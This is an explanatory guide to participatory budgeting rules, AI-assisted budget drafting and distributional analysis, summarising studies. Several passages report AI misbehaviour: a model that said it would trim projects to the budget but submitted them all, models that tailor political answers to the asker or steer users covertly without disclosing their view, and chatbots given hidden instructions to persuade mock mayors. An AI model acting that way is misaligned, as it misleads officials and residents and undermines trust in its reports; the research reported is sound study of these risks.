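A common alternative is to raise every voter's imaginary share in small steps, rerunning the whole method each time and stopping before the chosen projects exceed the real budget. When the share reaches $1,125, C's supporters can pay $45,000. A and C together cost $95,000, so both win. A report that names only Equal Shares would omit the step that decided between B and C.

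### Equal Shares in Swiss and Polish towns

In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau and the Polish towns of Wieliczka and Świecie became the first to use Equal Shares in participatory budgeting. Aarau had 50,000 Swiss francs to spend. Equal Shares funded 17 projects there, ten more than a vote count would have, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*.

A result with more winners isn't necessarily better. According to the same study, Equal Shares tends to choose less popular projects and, when applied to real past votes, can reject the four with the most support. Residents may need a good explanation when the favorite loses.

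Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, recounted the votes from real elections under both rules and found Equal Shares considerably fairer. Many cities protect smaller groups by splitting the money between districts in advance, so that the center can't take it all. The researchers also found that a city using a proportional rule like Equal Shares can often drop these divisions, which leaves voters better off overall because they can support projects anywhere.

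Yang and colleagues asked 180 Zurich university students to judge the results of a fictional vote under both rules. After reading an explanation, the students thought Equal Shares gave the fairer outcome. This finding would be more convincing if it came from people who had just lost a real project, such as a playground, to a less popular one.

### What the ballot asks, and who fills it in

Cities use very different ballots. According to Yang and colleagues, voters in Rome could choose up to three projects in 2019, while voters in Warsaw can choose up to 15. Strasbourg gave each voter five points to distribute, and Kraków asked voters to rank three projects.

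The ballot format can change which projects win even if residents' preferences stay the same. Suppose the trial allows only one vote per person. The sixty residents who like A and B split evenly, thirty for each, so C comes first with forty votes. A simple vote count would fund C and then, after a tie-break, either A or B. Equal Shares led to the same outcome, but here it happens by accident. If the sixty had all agreed to vote for A, A and C would certainly have won. If they had liked five similar projects, their votes would have been spread even more thinly.

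Real voters seem fairly consistent across ballot formats. The Zurich students voted on the same 24 projects six times, using a different format each time. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) compared the overall rankings from four of these ballots using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.81, so two ballots typically put roughly nine in ten pairs of projects in the same order. The other pairs still matter if one project is just above the funding cutoff and the other is just below it.

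The students found it easiest to approve projects or rank them, and thought that ranking five projects or distributing ten points expressed their views best. They clearly preferred ranking five projects when asked which ballot a city should use. Students at two of Switzerland's leading universities may find ranking easier than many residents would.

A bigger problem is that most residents don't take part. In Porto Alegre, fewer than 1,000 people attended in each of the first two years, according to figures that Gonçalves cites from a local organization. Attendance jumped to 8,000 in 1992, once residents could see the city building what they had asked for, and later passed 20,000 a year, which was still under 2% of the population. In smaller Brazilian municipalities, where the process takes less time, participation often reached 20% or more.

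Poorer residents are sometimes overrepresented at participatory budgeting assemblies. In 2002, women, retired people, unskilled workers, people on low incomes and Workers' Party supporters each made up a larger share of Porto Alegre's assemblies than of the city's population. However, the residents they elected to the participatory council typically had more education or income than the average resident. Moving the process online could change the mix again, since some people lack the equipment or skills to take part.

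Equal Shares protects minorities who vote, but it doesn't correct for low turnout, because it divides the money among voters rather than residents. Suppose twenty of C's forty supporters stay home. The eighty people who vote get $1,250 each, so C's remaining supporters have only $25,000 and can't buy it. If the city then raises everyone's share step by step, A's supporters can afford B before C's supporters can afford C, so A and B win. Porto Alegre's weights for poverty and need, by contrast, can direct money to a neighborhood even if few of its residents came to the assembly.

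### A counting rule written by AI

Researchers have begun to use language models to design the counting rules. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) presents LLMRule, a system that uses GPT-4o mini to write formulas for ranking projects. The system tests each formula on real elections, keeps the best and uses the model to combine or improve them. A formula scores well if it satisfies voters, but loses points if its results fall below a set level of fairness.

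The fairness measure covers each group of voters who agree on some projects and whose share of the budget could pay for them. It compares what the group's worst-off member received with what those projects would have provided, and averages the results over all such groups. A score of 1 means no group fell short.

The researchers used 617 elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. They developed the rules on small elections and tested them partly on large ones, measuring satisfaction as the money spent on projects that voters approved.

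| Rule, on large elections | Satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 97% | 0.69 |
| Equal Shares, with leftover money spent | 80% | 0.93 |
| LLMRule | 81% | 0.90 |

Thach and colleagues conclude that the AI-written rules generally satisfy voters better than existing proportional rules at a similar level of fairness. In this comparison, the gain in satisfaction is under two percentage points, and the fairness score is slightly lower. On smaller elections, LLMRule scored slightly higher on both measures. When the researchers measured satisfaction by the number of approved projects funded, LLMRule and Equal Shares both reached about 98% to 99% of the maximum.

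One of the formulas they publish is short enough to try on the example city's trial:

score = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget)

A and B each score √0.6 / 1.5, or about 0.52, and C scores √0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.45. The rule therefore funds A and B, and forty voters get nothing, as with a simple vote count. On the researchers' measure, this result has a fairness of 0.67, while funding A and C would have scored 1. The formula does well on average across hundreds of elections, but it guarantees nothing to a particular minority. Equal Shares does provide such a guarantee, which a city may reasonably value more than a small gain in average satisfaction.

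An AI-written rule is also harder to defend at a public meeting. A council member can explain that everyone got an equal share of the money, but would have much more trouble explaining why the formula takes the square root of a project's support. The system kept the square root because it scored well in tests, and nobody had argued for it as a principle.

### Guessing preferences from demographics

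Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested whether a model could choose projects without seeing any votes. They gave three open models 24 small elections, each with about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models saw the actual votes in one version, only the projects and each voter's age, sex and education in another, and the votes rewritten as ordinary sentences in a third.

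| What the model saw | Satisfaction, compared with a standard algorithm | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 67% | 80% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |
| Votes in ordinary sentences | 70% | 75% |

An answer was invalid if it exceeded the budget or did not follow the required format. One model listed five projects that cost over $800,000 in total, wrote that it would cut the list to fit the $500,000 budget, but then submitted all five.

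Damle and Faltings take the similar satisfaction scores as a sign that models can infer what a community wants from its demographics. It seems at least as likely that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. A short program that reads the votes would match the standard algorithm every time, while the models reached about two-thirds of its score. The models also weren't very accurate at guessing which projects would be popular. Their lists overlapped with the real top three-quarters of projects by 49% to 73%. If overlap means the share of those projects that a model also picked, choosing three-quarters of the list at random would score about 75%.

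A current assistant would probably avoid the budget errors by writing code to count the votes, but the main problem with guessing what residents want would remain. If a model assumes that older women want benches and young men want basketball courts, residents who want something else have no way to object, because the city never asked them.

### AI models in place of voters

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, an older open model, vote on the same 24 projects as the Zurich students, with the same ballot instructions. Each model voted 180 times, once for every student.

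The models' choices depended more on how the researchers asked than the students' choices did. GPT-4's rankings under different ballots agreed with each other at a tau of 0.71 and LLaMA-2's at about 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the students. When the researchers reversed the order of the list, LLaMA-2's new ranking was slightly closer to the opposite of its original ranking than to the original (−0.2). GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but when the researchers kept the projects in place and reversed only their ID numbers, some of its least popular projects rose toward the top. Human voters can also respond to the order of a list, and the experiment didn't test how much the students did.

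The problem appeared only when the researchers added up the votes and compared the totals. Nobody could have noticed it by reading individual votes, because the models generated convincing reasons for each one.

The simulated voters were also too alike. When they could approve any number of projects, the students chose from two to all 24, with a median of ten. GPT-4's simulated voters chose a median of five, with far less variation. They strongly favored transportation, especially bicycle projects, perhaps reflecting a stereotype of what Zurich students want. Raising the setting that makes a model's answers more random made the votes more varied but no closer to the students' votes.

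The researchers then gave the models a description of each student, based on the student's survey answers about districts, types of project and costs. With these descriptions, the match between GPT-4's overall ranking and the students' rose from 0.39 to 0.54, which means it put roughly three-quarters of the pairs of projects in the same order, compared with half for guessing. But GPT-4 followed the descriptions too closely, voting as if the students cared mainly about their own needs. The students gave only about half of their votes to their own district or favorite type of project, possibly because they also cared about other people's needs.

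Newer models may imitate voters better. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo, which suggests that models with additional data can predict the preferences of a whole group of participants more accurately than a sample of them can. Some supporters of the idea hope that personal AI agents could vote on many small questions under their owners' supervision, which might help people without time to attend meetings. An agent that a resident has instructed and can correct differs greatly from 180 voters that a budget office invented. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give residents the chance to hear an argument, change their minds or refuse to take part.

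### Reporting a vote in a budget draft

When a budget draft relies on a residents' vote, the assistant should name the counting rule and show which projects would have won under another. For the example city's trial, it could write: "A and B won by total votes, the rule the council adopted before voting began. A and C would have won under Equal Shares. One hundred people voted in a city of 40,000 households." The note should also describe the ballot and how the city spent any leftover money, since either could have changed the result.

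Officials should choose the rule before anyone votes. If the budget officer uploads the finished ballots and asks the assistant to "pick the fairest method", the assistant would in effect be choosing between B and C. It should explain this and ask which rule the city announced. If the city announced none, the officials with final authority over the money should choose one, and the draft should state that they did so after seeing the votes.

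Publishing the alternative result could make the losing side angrier and the vote seem arbitrary. But hiding it only works until someone with the ballots recounts them. The council can reduce the problem by testing several counting rules on old or invented ballots before the vote, when nobody knows which project each rule would favor.

Invented ballots are fine for this purpose, and simulated residents can also help staff find confusing project descriptions. Both become misleading when a draft presents them as evidence of what residents think. Suppose the budget officer needs "resident feedback" on the $200 household fee by tomorrow morning, and the city hasn't asked anyone. An assistant could write fifty believable comments in a minute, with neighborhoods and ages, but it should tell the officer there is no feedback to report. It can offer a short survey, or a list of likely complaints under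 the heading "Objections staff expect", but it shouldn't put either in the section on public consultation. Summarizing comments from real people, as Rochester Hills did, is different, because a council member who doubts the summary can read the originals.

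## Keeping the assistant's own priorities out of the draft

Officials' instructions and residents' votes don't cover every line of a budget. Suppose the example city's council exempts the fire department from cuts and residents vote for a new crossing. Somebody still has to divide the rest of the money, and an assistant that fills in the spreadsheet without asking will use whatever figures its training makes likely. Researchers have begun to measure those figures and how far people's own decisions shift toward an AI system's suggestions.

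### Four models divide a welfare budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4) to divide an entire national social budget among 72 spending lines in twelve categories. The models received the total ($390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany), a short description of the country's social problems, and an instruction to answer as a public policy expert. Each model did this six times per country, producing 48 budgets.

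The researchers compared these budgets with a rough European pattern built from official spending statistics. On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15%, compared with 40% to 45% in the European pattern. For Spain, they gave housing about 8.7%, compared with about 2%. The models also differed greatly from each other. GPT-4o gave Spanish pensions 7.9% and Claude gave them 25.6%, a difference of $69 billion a year.

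A model's country of origin did not predict its budget well. Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, produced the most similar allocations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same shares for Spain as for Germany. Repeating an identical request could change the budget more than changing the country did. DeepSeek gave Spanish health services anywhere from 7% to 24%, so an official who asked only once would not see how much the answer could vary.

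Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate rather than public accounts, since housing crises and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions do. That is plausible, but both prompts mentioned housing problems, so the models may have been responding to the prompts. Both prompts also mentioned an ageing population, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the low pension figures.

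### How much of the gap is real

Part of the pension gap arises because the reference and the models' budgets cover different categories. The reference covers only social protection, such as pensions, health care and family benefits. The models' 100% also had to cover education, justice and the environment, which left a smaller share for social protection. For a fairer comparison, the table for Spain includes only the five categories that appear in both, using the middle of each reference range.

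| Category | Models, whole budget | Reference, whole budget | Models, five categories only | Reference, five categories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. The pension gap shrinks but remains large, with the models giving about half the reference share instead of about a third. The housing gap grows from roughly four times the reference to six.

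The number of lines in each category may explain some of what remains. Pensions had five of the 72 lines and housing had seven, so a model that spread the money evenly would have given pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%. GPT-4o's pension figure and the models' average for housing are both close to those shares. The researchers didn't vary the number of lines, so this is only a guess. If it's right, and a city's parks department lists its work on ten lines while the library system uses three, an assistant might favor parks just because it has more lines. Staff can check for this by merging some lines and asking again.

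The study's significance tests have a more basic problem. To check whether the models really differed, the researchers calculated a statistic called H, which ranks the budgets by how much they gave a category and grows as the models' ranks move further apart. With 24 budgets per country, H is largest when all six budgets from one model rank above all six from the next, and so on down. The ranks of the four models then add up to 21, 57, 93 and 129, and

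H = 12 / (24 × 25) × (21² + 57² + 93² + 129²) / 6 − 3 × 25 = 21.6.

Ties can raise this limit slightly, to 23. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report 49.5 for justice spending in Spain, and four other Spanish categories also exceed the limit. They probably counted every spending line as a separate observation. But the five pension lines in one budget aren't independent, because a model that sets a high total for pensions will raise most of them together, so the tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

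The largest difference is in pensions, and it is clear without a statistical test. All six of Claude's Spanish budgets allocated between 24% and 26% to pensions, about three times GPT-4o's average.

Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show that the models were wrong, because past spending doesn't establish what a government ought to spend. A young Spaniard who can't afford rent might well prefer the models' budget. That budget would still be useless as a draft for next year, since Spain owes most of its pensions under existing law and couldn't halve them in one budget. The disagreement between models probably matters more to a city choosing an assistant, because if officials don't state their priorities, their choice of supplier can change who gets the money.

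### Newer models and softer leanings

All four models were old by the end of 2026. There seems to be no published test of how the strongest current models divide a whole public budget, but several studies measure newer models' political leanings in other ways.

A model's measured political leaning depends heavily on the test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and all of them landed to the left of the average member of parliament. Eight flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then voted on 48 real Swiss referenda after reading the government's summary of each. Most of the eight agreed more with centrist parties than with the left.

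The second result may make the models look better than they are. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 votes, but the referenda took place between 2021 and 2026, so the model may have learned many of the results in training.

Two of the models rejected most proposals. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. In budget work, a tendency to vote against change would favor last year's allocation. Barmettler also found that Mistral's answers were consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only half the time, so a city that drafts in English and Spanish may get different advice in each. The study left out the questionnaire's eight budget-allocation questions because their format didn't suit the statistical method.

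An assistant's leanings also vary with the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that six leading models answered political questionnaires differently when only the asker's stated identity changed. An assistant that knows the mayor's party could therefore produce a different "neutral" draft from one that doesn't.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's leaning from its user's. They put 220 questions with no agreed answer, 50 of them about public policy, to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They first forced each model to pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it either to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way think the question through.

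When asked to argue, all six models made a strong case for either side and showed almost no trace of which side they had picked. But when advising on public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok tended to push its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and an open model called Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

The influence was often hard to see. Across all the subjects, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had picked the opposite side, and 16% of the time if it had picked the same one. In about 85% of the critical replies, the model never disclosed that it had a view. Models that simply agreed with the user had leanings too. The researchers could use the most compliant model's internal activity to identify which side it had picked on public policy, with 88% accuracy against a baseline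 of 53%.

A model that declines to give a verdict may not be the safest choice for a government that needs budget figures. In a study by Pradhan and colleagues, Sonnet and Muse Glimmer were almost indistinguishable as advisers, but when forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Drafting a budget also forces choices, because an assistant has to propose amounts for libraries and roads even if it never says which matters more. The study tested advice rather than allocations, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, so a city's assistant might behave differently.

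### What a slanted chatbot did to 299 mayors

An assistant's leaning matters less if officials ignore it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. Each participant entered an allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then entered a final one.

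The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with hidden instructions. One version had to answer as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more money for public safety and veterans. A second version took a radical left position and favored schools and welfare, and a third was neutral. Participants didn't know there were different versions.

People moved toward the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the leftover money.

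| Participants and chatbot | Schools | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are changes from each person's first allocation. The cuts to schools among Democrats and to public safety among Republicans differ clearly from the changes people made with the neutral chatbot, but some of the other changes don't. If an official shifted 5.7% of the example city's whole general fund, $11.4 million would move, which is more than the gap the city is trying to close. Nobody has shown that an official would do this with a full budget, where law and contracts fix much of the spending.

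The hidden instructions also told the chatbot not to use exact numbers, so participants had no figures to copy. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values, but they emphasized different things. The conservative version focused on the safety of citizens, and the liberal version on fairness and vulnerable residents. A city can't make an assistant neutral just by stopping it from recommending percentages.

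Participants made it easy for the chatbot to influence them, since about 48% asked for its opinion on the budget and only 20% asked for facts. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased. They were swayed about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing the bias. People who said they knew more about AI may have been swayed slightly less.

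The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary assistant would influence an experienced official. Its instructions were extreme, the participants had nothing at stake, and Fisher and colleagues measured the effect only immediately afterward. A real mayor also has staff and opponents who will challenge the figures. But GPT-3.5 was much weaker than current models, which may be more persuasive.

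### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

A much larger experiment found that a hidden agenda had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

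The researchers expressed the results as votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved 21% of participants to the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert argument moved about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a small shift.

The main reason seems to be that covert persuasion rarely had a chance to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words versus 212 in the open conversation. People who received more mentions were no more persuaded.

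An assistant has far more opportunities to influence views on public spending when it helps a budget officer, who mentions the subject in every request, than when it helps someone with recipes and travel, who may never mention it. A smaller test within the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented social media favorably or gave a balanced account. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hints, and about 60% of the shift remained three weeks later.

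An ordinary assistant's influence on a budget officer is probably somewhere between the two main results. The subject always comes up, as in the open conversation, but most assistants have no instruction to win the argument. Users may also notice a bias. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group did and were a little less willing to keep using it. Those participants could switch to another product, but a city employee usually has to use whatever the city has bought.

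### The pull of the first figures

A budget assistant usually gives numbers, and these can also influence people through anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. For example, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites research showing that a sponsored search result in first place affects what consumers choose.

The closest test of an AI-written allocation concerns pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical retirement balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on the results. Each person then saw one of two AI recommendations, one much riskier than the other, and could revise their allocation. About 81% did, and nearly all of them moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway.

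About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices, which the researchers could measure because they randomly assigned who saw which one. Adding a short explanation of the reasoning had no detectable effect, so attaching a rationale to a single draft may do little to reduce the draft's influence on readers.

Suppose one draft cuts the example city's $10.5 million parks service by 2% and another cuts it by 8%. If council members responded as the Korean employees did, seeing one draft rather than the other would change the final cut by about 2.2 percentage points, or $233,000.

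Council members might respond less, because they answer to voters and colleagues. They might also respond more, because participants in Choi and colleagues' study and the mayors in Fisher's had already chosen an allocation, while a budget officer who begins by typing "close the gap" has no earlier figures to compare with the draft.

Experts can anchor on a suggested figure too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people making estimates in pathology moved about halfway toward an AI system's figure, whether or not this improved their estimates. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure, which is normal in a budget office in the weeks before a deadline.

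In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran almost 6,000 simulated discussions in which AI agents divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. Agents that spoke later had more influence on the final budget, and so did agents that stated their preferences as numbers. AI agents may not respond to order as people do, but the result is a reason to doubt that any position in a list of options is neutral.

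The same researchers also had 746 people divide such a budget before and after taking part in AI-assisted discussions. On average, people changed 13.9 to 15.4 percentage points of their budget, depending on whether an AI agent spoke for them or they spoke for themselves. The experiment had no group that filled in the form twice without a discussion, so some of the change may have had other causes. Still, the results suggest that many people's first answer about a budget isn't very firm, which makes the order of a conversation more important.

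### Getting priorities before numbers

The assistant should ask its questions about new revenue and exempt departments before it shows any figures, and have the budget officer write down the answers to compare with later drafts. This won't prevent all influence, since participants in both allocation experiments also recorded their positions first and still changed them. But if the officer began by wanting $4 million in new revenue and ends with none, the assistant can point out the change and ask what prompted it. New information would be a good reason, but if the officer can't think of a good reason, the earlier figure is worth reconsidering.

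The assistant should then work from the adopted budget instead of inventing an allocation. The models in the Spanish and German experiment received a total and a list of problems but no current budget, and they proposed pension cuts that no government could make. If the assistant starts with the $200 million cost of the example city's current services and lists each proposed change, readers can ask who wanted each one.

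Because it starts from last year's figures, this draft will favor existing spending. The effect could be worse with a model that tends to reject change, as Grok and Mistral did in the Swiss referenda. The adopted budget is still a better starting point than a model's default, because elected officials voted for it and can vote to change it. The council can name any service it wants to reconsider from the beginning, and the assistant can leave that line open until officials decide.

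### Offering several allocations

When officials haven't settled a large choice, the assistant should offer several allocations, each serving an aim that someone with authority or a party to the debate has stated. For the example city, the list might look like this.

| Stated aim | Fee per household | Property tax rise per $1,000 | Cut to services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new taxes or fees, same cut for everyone | $0 | $0 | 4% |
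| No new taxes or fees, half the fund exempt | $0 | $0 | 8% for the rest |
| Keep current services, every household pays the same | $200 | $0 | None |
| Keep current services, owners of costlier homes pay more | $0 | $0.80 | None |
| Split the gap evenly between revenue and cuts | $0 | $0.40 | 2% |

All five rows close the gap. The last row isn't the only way to meet its aim, because a $100 fee with a 2% cut would also split the gap evenly. The assistant should mention this alternative, or it will have made the choice of the property tax itself.

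With such a list, the assistant can answer people who ask for its opinion, as nearly half of Fisher's participants did. It can give a conditional recommendation, which names the best option for a given goal. If the council most wants to avoid new charges, one of the first two rows is best, and if it most wants to keep current services, the third or fourth is. This answer is consistent with developers' rules on objectivity, and the officer still has to say which goal matters most.

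A list of options can steer people too. If four of five options were different kinds of cuts, a tax increase would look eccentric. An extreme option at each end can make the middle one look moderate, even if nobody asked for that option. The aims should therefore come from council resolutions, the mayor's instructions or members' proposals. If the assistant thinks an aim is missing, it can add one and label it as its own suggestion.

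The descriptions matter as much as the figures, since Fisher's chatbot swayed people without giving any figures. The options therefore need the same even treatment as those in a staff memo. Pradhan and colleagues found that models showed almost no trace of their own side when arguing a position on request, but more when advising. Staff could therefore ask for the strongest honest case for each option in a separate conversation and put the cases side by side, instead of asking for one comparison. Nobody seems to have tried this on a budget, and the cases would still need to be checked for exaggeration.

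Different readers should see the options in different orders, so that one option doesn't get the best position every time. For a council of five, the assistant can produce five copies, each starting with a different option. The options then need names, such as "even split", because "option two" would mean something different in each copy. If the law or printing constraints require a single version, the assistant can use a simple rule, such as alphabetical order, and state it in the document. Neither method removes the effect of order on an individual reader.

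The assistant should save this treatment for the few choices that move the most money or affect people most seriously. For routine lines, it can follow the adopted budget and note any changes.

### Testing the practice on people who make budgets

The case for these steps is inferred from experiments on other questions. No published study seems to have tested whether asking for priorities first, or showing several allocations, makes officials less dependent on an assistant's figures. Most participants in the experiments were paid volunteers deciding alone, while a council argues as a group. Members with opposing views might cancel out a draft's influence, or they might strengthen it by all bargaining from the same starting figure.

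An association of cities could find out fairly cheaply, using the method of the pension experiment. It would need finance staff and council members from many cities, because one city has too few. Some participants would see a draft with a 2% parks cut and others one with an 8% cut, and all of them would then set the cut themselves. The share of the difference that passes through is

(average final cut after the 8% draft − average final cut after the 2% draft) / 6.

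If the averages were 6.2% and 4.0%, for example, about 37% would pass through. A second pair of groups would get the same drafts after writing down their own priorities. A third pair would see both allocations together, in opposite orders, so any remaining difference would come from the order alone. If writing down priorities barely lowered that percentage and showing both allocations lowered it a lot, cities could skip the writing and spend the time on better alternatives.

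## Showing who gains and who loses

A list of budget measures shows how much each one raises or saves, but not which households end up with less. To find that out, staff need a distributional analysis, which estimates how a measure's costs and benefits fall on different groups. If the budget officer asks for one, the assistant should produce it. It is harder to know what to do when the officer doesn't mention the subject, as in "Write up the $200 household fee for Thursday's council packet."

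The assistant should raise a distributional effect without being asked when the effect is large for the people it reaches, those people form an identifiable group, a reader wouldn't notice the effect from the draft, and knowing about it could change the decision. The household fee meets all four conditions. It takes eight times as large a share of a $25,000 income as of a $200,000 income, which a reader would miss because "$200 per household" sounds like an equal burden, and the council has other ways to close the gap.

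### When a sentence is enough

Staff should judge the size of an effect by what each affected person loses, not by its share of the budget. North Lanarkshire Council's *Reduction in Growth Revenue Budget 20%* (2026), a Scottish assessment of a £26,000 saving, lists the effect on residents as "No impact". That may be true, since the council expected to manage within its remaining resources, but the small sum doesn't prove it. If the same £26,000 came from a lunch club for thirty disabled people, each would lose about £870 worth of service a year.

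A much larger saving may need only a short note. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Equalities Impact Assessment (EIA) 2026/27* covers a £1.3 million saving from a staff reorganization in a few sentences. The London council expected a neutral effect on legally protected groups because the saving came from back-office roles, and it planned further assessments for each affected service area. The note's length is about right because it includes a reason a council member can challenge.

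Often the assistant should not add a note about who gains and who loses. A proposal titled "End free bus passes for pensioners" doesn't need one, because the title already makes clear that pensioners will pay more. Canceling an unused software license, making a debt payment the city can't lawfully skip, and fixing the column widths in a spreadsheet don't need one either.

### The fee and the property tax

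The assistant can work out what the fee and the property tax would cost a few typical households. The tax rise is $0.80 per $1,000 of taxable value, and the figures assume that each household owns its home.

| Household | Fee | Share of income | Property tax rise | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 income, $150,000 home | $200 | 0.80% | $120 | 0.48% |
| $200,000 income, $600,000 home | $200 | 0.10% | $480 | 0.24% |
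| Pensioner with $25,000 income, $600,000 home | $200 | 0.80% | $480 | 1.92% |

For the first two households, both charges are regressive, taking a larger share of income from the poorer one. The property tax is less regressive because it takes twice the share, while the fee takes eight times. It also costs less than the fee for any home worth under $250,000, the city's average. But the pensioner would pay nearly 2% of a year's income in property tax, four times as much as the other household on $25,000.

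People can disagree about which charge is fairer. Those who think every household gets about the same protection from the fire department may prefer the fee. Those who think taxes should depend on ability to pay still have to decide whether a pensioner with little cash and a valuable house has that ability. The council could also let pensioners postpone the tax until they sell their homes, but it would need to find the money elsewhere until then.

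The choice of households can slant the result. Suppose the council tells the assistant to report any effect above 0.5% of income. If the assistant checked only the first two households, it would report the fee but not the tax, which peaks at 0.48% for those two. Adding the pensioner reverses that impression. The council also needs to know how many such pensioners the city has, and the property tax roll isn't enough to count them because it lists home values but not incomes.

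The cost to renters is harder to calculate. If a tenant with an income of $25,000 lives in a $150,000 home, the landlord gets the $120 bill and may add all, some or none of it to the rent. The assistant should therefore give the tenant's cost as a range, from zero to 0.48% of income.

Even the choice between dollars and percentages can influence readers. In dollars, the owner of the $600,000 home, who has an income of $200,000, pays four times as much property tax as the first household, which makes the tax look hard on the rich. As a share of income, the richer owner pays half as much. In *A paycheck half-empty or half-full?* (Reimers, 2009), people online divided a £19,000 tax bill between Andy, who earned £50,000, and Bob, who earned £20,000. When they saw tax as a percentage of income, they assigned Andy about £15,300. When they saw it in pounds, they assigned him about £13,800, close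 to the £13,600 he would owe under a flat rate. The difference was much smaller when they saw what each man had left after tax.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues for reporting tax changes as percentages of income. It criticized a Vox article for saying that a tax plan would give the top 1% a cut 103 times larger than the poorest fifth's, without comparing either cut with people's incomes. The criticism is reasonable, but a pensioner who loses 1.92% of her income also needs to know that she has to find $480, so the assistant should give both figures.

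### What a 4% cut costs each household

The 4% cut removes $8 million of services, an average of $200 per household, but the effect on a particular household depends on which services it uses. Without data on who uses which services, an analyst has to assume how the loss is spread.

CBO's *Distributional Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) analyzes that year's package of tax and spending changes, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Nobody uses defense or border security individually, so CBO allocated half of this kind of spending by population and half in proportion to income. Here is the example city's cut under that rule and two alternatives, assuming households are the same size and have an average income of $80,000.

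| How the analyst spreads the $8 million | Loss on a $25,000 income | Loss on a $200,000 income |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $200 (0.80%) | $200 (0.10%) |
| Half equally, half by income | $131 (0.53%) | $350 (0.18%) |
| By income | $63 (0.25%) | $500 (0.25%) |

The cut is exactly as regressive as the fee under the first assumption and takes the same share from everyone under the last, even though the city has learned nothing new about its residents.

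For services that people use individually, such as schools and health care, the British finance ministry uses survey data to estimate each household's probability of using a service, then divides the spending accordingly (HM Treasury, *Impact on households*, 2025). Suppose the example city's parks programs would lose $420,000 under the 4% cut. The city surveys residents and finds that 60% of the 10,000 households with incomes under $40,000 use the programs, compared with 20% of the other 30,000. The 12,000 households that use them would lose $35 each. Averaged over all households in each group, the loss would be $21 for poorer households and $7 for the rest.

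Even these figures measure a service's value by what it costs to provide. A family whose children learn to swim at the east pool may value it at far more than $35. If the parks department made the whole saving by closing that pool, people who swim at the other one might lose nothing.

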